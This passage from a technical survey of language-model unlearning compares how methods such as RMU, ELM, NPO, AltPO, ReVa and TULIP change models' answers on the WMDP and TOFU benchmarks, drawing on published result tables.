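| No retain loss | 24.3% | 23.6% | 1.2 | 22.0 |

Trained without the fluency loss, the model forgets slightly more biology and keeps nearly all its general ability, but it writes gibberish on the erased subject, with a reverse perplexity even higher than the 24.8 measured for RMU on the same model. This version keeps the erase loss, which specifies a probability for every possible next token, but only within passages written by experts. Specifying what the model should output instead therefore seems to produce readable answers only if training also covers the kind of text the model will be continuing.

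The text used to train for fluency doesn't have to be about the hazardous subject. Training on random WikiText (passages from Wikipedia) lowered reverse perplexity from 29.8 to 13.1, almost nine-tenths of the improvement from the full fluency loss. The replies were readable but awkward and tended to be unrelated to the question. The novice-like continuations that full ELM trains on mainly make the replies more relevant.

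Gandikota and colleagues print answers from five versions of ELM to the same question about vaccine development. Full ELM's answer was a meaningless guess about the viruses and a statement that the topic was too dangerous. The WikiText version's answer was a refusal to discuss abortion, which the question hadn't mentioned. With a random erase target, the model produced what looks like a damaged chat log containing the garbled phrase "gene polynom". With both parts random, it counted through copies of "crefactor", and without the fluency loss, it produced only the HTML tag for a line break.

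These are single examples, and the last may be unusual. Repeated tags are easy to predict, so a reverse perplexity of 29.8 suggests that most of that version's answers were more varied. The random erase target scored as well as full ELM on this measure, although its printed answer was incoherent. That target removed about four-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing in cybersecurity but only a sixth in biology, so some of its fluent text may be competent biology.

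TOFU provides a comparison that is almost as well controlled. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, compared three methods that share a retain loss and can all be written with the same forget loss:

forget loss = −(2/β) · log σ(β·log r_alt − β·log r_forget)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and r_forget is the likelihood of the forgotten answer divided by its likelihood under the original model. r_alt is the same ratio for an alternative answer. Removing the r_alt term gives NPO. IdkPO uses "I don't know" as the alternative. AltPO, which Mekala and colleagues propose, uses plausible false answers that the model itself generates when prompted to change the facts.

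GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply about a forgotten author was sensible and consistent with the question. The table gives the share that passed, averaged over three runs with Llama-2:

| Authors forgotten | NPO, no alternative | IdkPO | AltPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 100% | 83% |
| 5% | 35% | 66% | 83% |
| 10% | 20% | 65% | 86% |

Training the model to give either alternative answer produced more sensible replies than giving it no alternative. AltPO's lead over NPO grew steadily with the number of authors to forget, from 18 to 66 percentage points, while IdkPO's lead dipped when 5% of authors were to be forgotten and was largest at 10%. Mekala and colleagues argue that NPO gives the model no guidance on what to write. They think "I don't know" works less well than a plausible answer because it is less like the original answers, so the weights have to change more. The 1% result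 doesn't fit this second argument, although with so few authors the weights may not have to change much for either answer.

AltPO trains the model to give "sensible" but false replies. It uses several alternative replies for each question because training on only one would teach the model to repeat that falsehood confidently. Liu and colleagues averaged over replacement names for a similar reason.

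In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), another language model writes a reply to every forget question. The reply explains why the question falls within the scope of unlearning, then gives a coherent answer without the sensitive content. Training makes this reply more likely and the original reply less likely. The developer thus chooses both the refusal and the substitute answer, at least for the questions in the forget set.

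### Changing only the direction of the push

RMU pushes activations toward a vector with no meaning. *Beyond Forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a meaningful direction changes the model's behaviour. It shifts each activation on the forget data by c·v, where v has length 1. In one version v is random. In the others it comes from a simple classifier trained on activations, for example to distinguish true answers from false ones. A random direction is a fair control because it almost certainly has little to do with truth. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a uniformly random direction and any given vector has about a 99.9% chance of falling between −0.05 and 0.05.

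On Zephyr-7B, both directions brought the WMDP score close to chance, at 25.6% for the random direction and 28.2% for the truth direction. But their results differed on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On questions with one right answer, the original model scored 39.0%, the random version 38.4%, and the truth version 44.9%.

A direction from negative toward positive sentiment had a larger effect. The original model correctly labelled 82.5% of negative sentences from film reviews, and the version with a random direction got 77.1% right. The version with the sentiment direction got only 43.9% right, mostly because it called negative sentences positive. Its WMDP score was 26.5%, about the same as with a random direction.

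The direction of the push therefore affects behaviour that WMDP doesn't measure. The behaviour tests used other subjects, so these experiments don't show what the models write about hazardous biology. Training on biology and cybersecurity texts also changed how the models handled film reviews, which is an unwanted side effect.

### Strength and the retain loss

In the Zephyr-7B experiments, removing ELM's retain loss does the most damage. The model's scores fall to 23.6% on MMLU, slightly below chance, and 1.2 on MT-Bench, so it can no longer hold a conversation on any subject.

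Gandikota and colleagues also varied the weight of each loss on Llama3-8B while keeping the other two at 1. The table shows the measures that each loss affects most:

| Weight | Varying erase: biology | Varying retain: biology | Varying retain: MMLU | Varying fluency: biology | Varying fluency: reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 24% | 28% | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 31% | 61% | 34% | 8.3 |
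| 1 | 37% | 37% | 62% | 37% | 7.9 |
| 1.5 | 34% | 38% | 62% | 39% | 12.0 |
| 2 | 35% | 37% | 62% | 35% | 11.6 |

Including a loss at all matters much more than its exact weight. Half the normal retain weight brings MMLU back from 24% to 61%, and half the normal fluency weight removes most of the gibberish. At full weight, each loss also weakens the unlearning, leaving the biology score about 10 points higher than it would be without that loss.

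Gandikota and colleagues conclude that a higher fluency weight improves fluency, but reverse perplexity falls only up to a weight of 1 and then rises again. Reverse perplexity also changes from 12.5 to 7.9 to 9.8 as the erase weight increases from 0.5 to 1.5, so differences of a few points may be chance variation between runs. It is slightly unclear which model they used. At weights of 1, the MMLU score and reverse perplexity are closer to the paper's main results for Llama3-8B-Instruct (61.6% and 7.4) than to those for Llama3-8B (57.2% and 4.5).

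The sweep shows how strength affects scores but not how it affects answers. The best evidence on answers is still Yuan and colleagues' maximum-entropy run on TOFU. With the same method and question, the model answered correctly after one pass through the data but produced unreadable text after a second.

### Model size

The fluency loss was unnecessary on two larger models. Without it, reverse perplexity was 5.1 on Qwen2.5-32B and 4.3 on Llama3-70B, compared with 4.8 on both models with it. Biology scores were between 32% and 34% in all four cases, and MMLU changed by at most half a point. On Llama3-8B, leaving out the loss raised reverse perplexity from 7.9 to 22.3. The difference between the two Llama3 models suggests that size matters, but two sizes are too few to show at what size the loss becomes unnecessary.

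Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models have more precise internal classifiers. A larger model would then better predict how a novice's text differs from an expert's, so its erase target would more closely resemble real novice writing. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't measure how well models of different sizes distinguish novice text from expert text.

Larger models may instead be better at continuing unusual text. If so, the erase target could be just as odd as in a small model, but the large model would recover after a strange word, while the small one would start producing gibberish. Training Llama3-8B toward the erase target computed by Llama3-70B, without a fluency loss, could distinguish these explanations. Readable answers would favour the classifier hypothesis, and gibberish would suggest that the small model can't continue even a good imitation of a novice.

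Results on 7-billion-parameter models may exaggerate how much gibberish a method would cause in a larger model. This applies mainly to methods like ELM, which train the model toward a set of word probabilities. RMU trains toward a random vector, which doesn't become more like language in a larger model, and Li and colleagues' RMU version of Yi-34B still wrote gibberish.

### Where the change acts

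TULIP selects a layer separately for each token to be unlearned. To test whether this helps other methods, Kim and colleagues applied those methods' losses at the same layers. For methods based on output probabilities, this presumably means using the logit lens to compute the probabilities from an intermediate layer, so that the loss on a token can't change the layers above the one selected for it.

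They used Llama-3.1-8B and made it forget 5% of the TOFU authors. Utility is the average word overlap with correct answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts:

| Method | Utility, original method | Utility, TULIP's layers | Forgetting score, original method | Forgetting score, TULIP's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
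| SimNPO | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The three methods based on output probabilities regained almost all the utility they had lost. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that much of the general damage from these methods comes from changing the later layers, which turn a finished prediction into a word. The forgetting scores are less reliable because each comes from a single run. In the paper's main experiments, NPO's score on this task had a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, about as large as its improvement here.

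Utility covers only questions that the model should still answer, and the forgetting score compares the probabilities of prepared sentences, so neither measures what kind of answer the model gives about a forgotten topic. For example, a GradDiff model with a utility of 0.94 could still repeat one token whenever someone asks about a forgotten author.

Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence of how a design choice affects the kind of answer, because they applied ReVa at four layers of an RMU model. With ReVa at layer 15, the model declined 61.7% of open questions on hazardous biology, compared with 43.3% at layer 24. The multiple-choice score stayed between 28.8% and 31.1% across the four layers, so the choice of layer affected how often the model declined but had little effect on how much it seemed to have forgotten. Gu and colleagues used layer 18 for their main results. The model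 declined slightly less often there than at layer 15, but it kept to more of its refusals when asked a follow-up question.

The best location may also depend on what the model should lose. Atil and colleagues found that an RMU-like loss reduced toxic language by only 2–3%, while a loss that acted on nine layers, with a separate direction for each, reduced it by 6–24%. They also found that the direction associated with toxicity changes considerably from layer to layer, so one target at one layer would miss much of it. The two methods used different losses, so the number of layers may not explain the whole improvement.

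### Whether forgetting comes before refusal

ReVa normally starts from an RMU model. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU, the refusal training had almost no effect:

| Zephyr-7B | Multiple-choice score | Declined open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| ReVa at layer 18, without RMU | 64.7% | 2.4% |
| ReVa at layer 18, after RMU | 30.6% | 60.9% |

The results at the other three layers were similar, with rejection rates between 1.7% and 2.7% and scores between 64% and 65%. The model hardly refused at all, although Gu and colleagues conclude that aligning a model with refusal before forgetting produces only superficial refusals.

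RMU may help by separating the forget texts from ordinary text. In an intact model, a biology paper and a Wikipedia article probably have similar activations at layer 18, and the heavily weighted retain loss penalizes any change that affects both. After RMU, their activations differ sharply, so ReVa's short training can redirect one group without disturbing the other. Nobody has measured whether this explains the result here. Forgetting first isn't always necessary, since LUNAR makes an intact model decline questions about a small set of facts.

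The experiment tests whether RMU is needed but doesn't test whether it has to come first. Applying ReVa before RMU would probably fail for a different reason, because RMU would push the activations away from the refusal state that ReVa had just taught.

A developer can also choose the reply after training. *BLADE* suggests converting its model's non-language outputs into a standard "I don't know" during generation, and argues that this wouldn't restore the forgotten knowledge. This could work for a model that people use through a website, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the conversion and will see the original nonsense.

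### Documents, questions and the position of a refusal

The WMDP forget texts are raw documents, which suit RMU because it only needs activations from passages on the subject. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that other methods had difficulty with these documents on Gemma-2-2b, especially in biology. These methods could reach a low loss and still fail to unlearn. The researchers therefore used a language model to turn the documents into questions and answers.

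This difference makes sense for gradient ascent. Training on a paper lowers the probability of each next word in the paper, which may have little effect on the first word of a reply to a user, while training on a question with an answer lowers the probability of the reply itself. But *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* changed the retain data as well as the forget data, so its results don't isolate the effect of format. It also doesn't compare the kinds of answer that the two formats produce.

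The forget texts may not cover the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for words of at least seven characters from each correct WMDP answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many matches were coincidental. The search ignores short technical terms, so it may also miss some real overlap. Still, a model trained to suppress only the wording of the forget texts could answer many cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score to near chance, so its effect evidently extends beyond the exact content of the texts.

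Even when a model is trained on questions, the effect may not carry over to new ones. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B on random answers to two-option questions, which fully specifies the output for those questions. The model guessed on new questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but it still answered new science questions accurately, even when they closely resembled the training questions. Using 1,000 examples instead of 100 made little difference. The experiment tested skills through forced choices rather than written answers about hazardous facts, but it suggests that a model could give its trained reply to familiar questions and still answer unfamiliar ones correctly.

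The position of a refusal in the training text also affects how well a model forgets. Peleg and colleagues found that putting the refusal directly after the question made forgetting worse, even though the training loss fell below 0.000001. Forgetting improved when they sometimes placed part of an answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop after starting to answer. This supports the view that IDK training masks knowledge because it mainly changes how a reply begins.

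Peleg and colleagues also found that pairing each forget question with a similar retain question improved results for every method they tested. Training on these pairs teaches the model to distinguish a question about the Challenger disaster from a harmless question with nearly the same wording.

### Methods and their usual outputs

The table combines these experiments with the answers described in earlier sections. Most entries under "usual output" come from comparisons of whole methods, so they describe typical settings rather than the effect of one design choice. Some are also disputable. For example, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes ELM's target as producing "refusal-like outputs", but most published ELM answers change the subject without clearly refusing.

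| Method | What its loss specifies | Where it acts | Usual output | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, GradDiff | Lower probability for the forgotten text, with no replacement | Final probabilities | One repeated token | Fluent wrong names or mangled true names on TOFU |
| NPO, SimNPO | The same, with a push that weakens during training | Final probabilities | Repetition after heavy training, fluent wrong facts after milder training | The true answer in a reworded sentence |
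| Maximum entropy | Equal probability for every token | Final probabilities | Fragments of words in mixed alphabets | One letter repeated hundreds of times |
| RMU | A random vector for activations, with no text | One layer, usually early | Incoherent text | An invented drug description, a repeated word, or a true name followed by nonsense |
| Harry Potter method | A generic next token at each position | Final probabilities | Generic or invented substitute | True details such as the name Hogwarts |
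| ReLearn | A vague answer to each question | Final probabilities | Vague text on the right topic | Invented details |
| AltPO | Several false answers to each question | Final probabilities | Plausible invention | Replies that make no sense or contradict the question |
| ELM | A novice's probabilities and a change of topic | Final probabilities, by changing early layers | Readable digression | Invented claims, or gibberish from small models without the fluency loss |
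| IDK+AP | A written refusal or admission of ignorance | Final probabilities | Refusal that may mask knowledge | Few refusals on one of two models tested for hazardous biology |
| LUNAR | A shift toward activations that lead to declining | One layer | Statement that the information is unavailable | A placeholder name, or part of the true name |
| RMU followed by ReVa | Activations that lead to "I don't know" | Layer 7, then layer 18 | Admission of ignorance | An ordinary option in multiple-choice tests, and fewer refusals after repeated questions |
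| TULIP | No alignment with the correct token | A layer chosen for each token | Plausible wrong name | Unknown for hazardous subjects, because the printed answers concern invented authors |
| OBLIVIATE | The model's own predictions without the subject's vocabulary | Final probabilities | Blank or generic completion | A normal reply when the prompt lacks the forgotten word or name |
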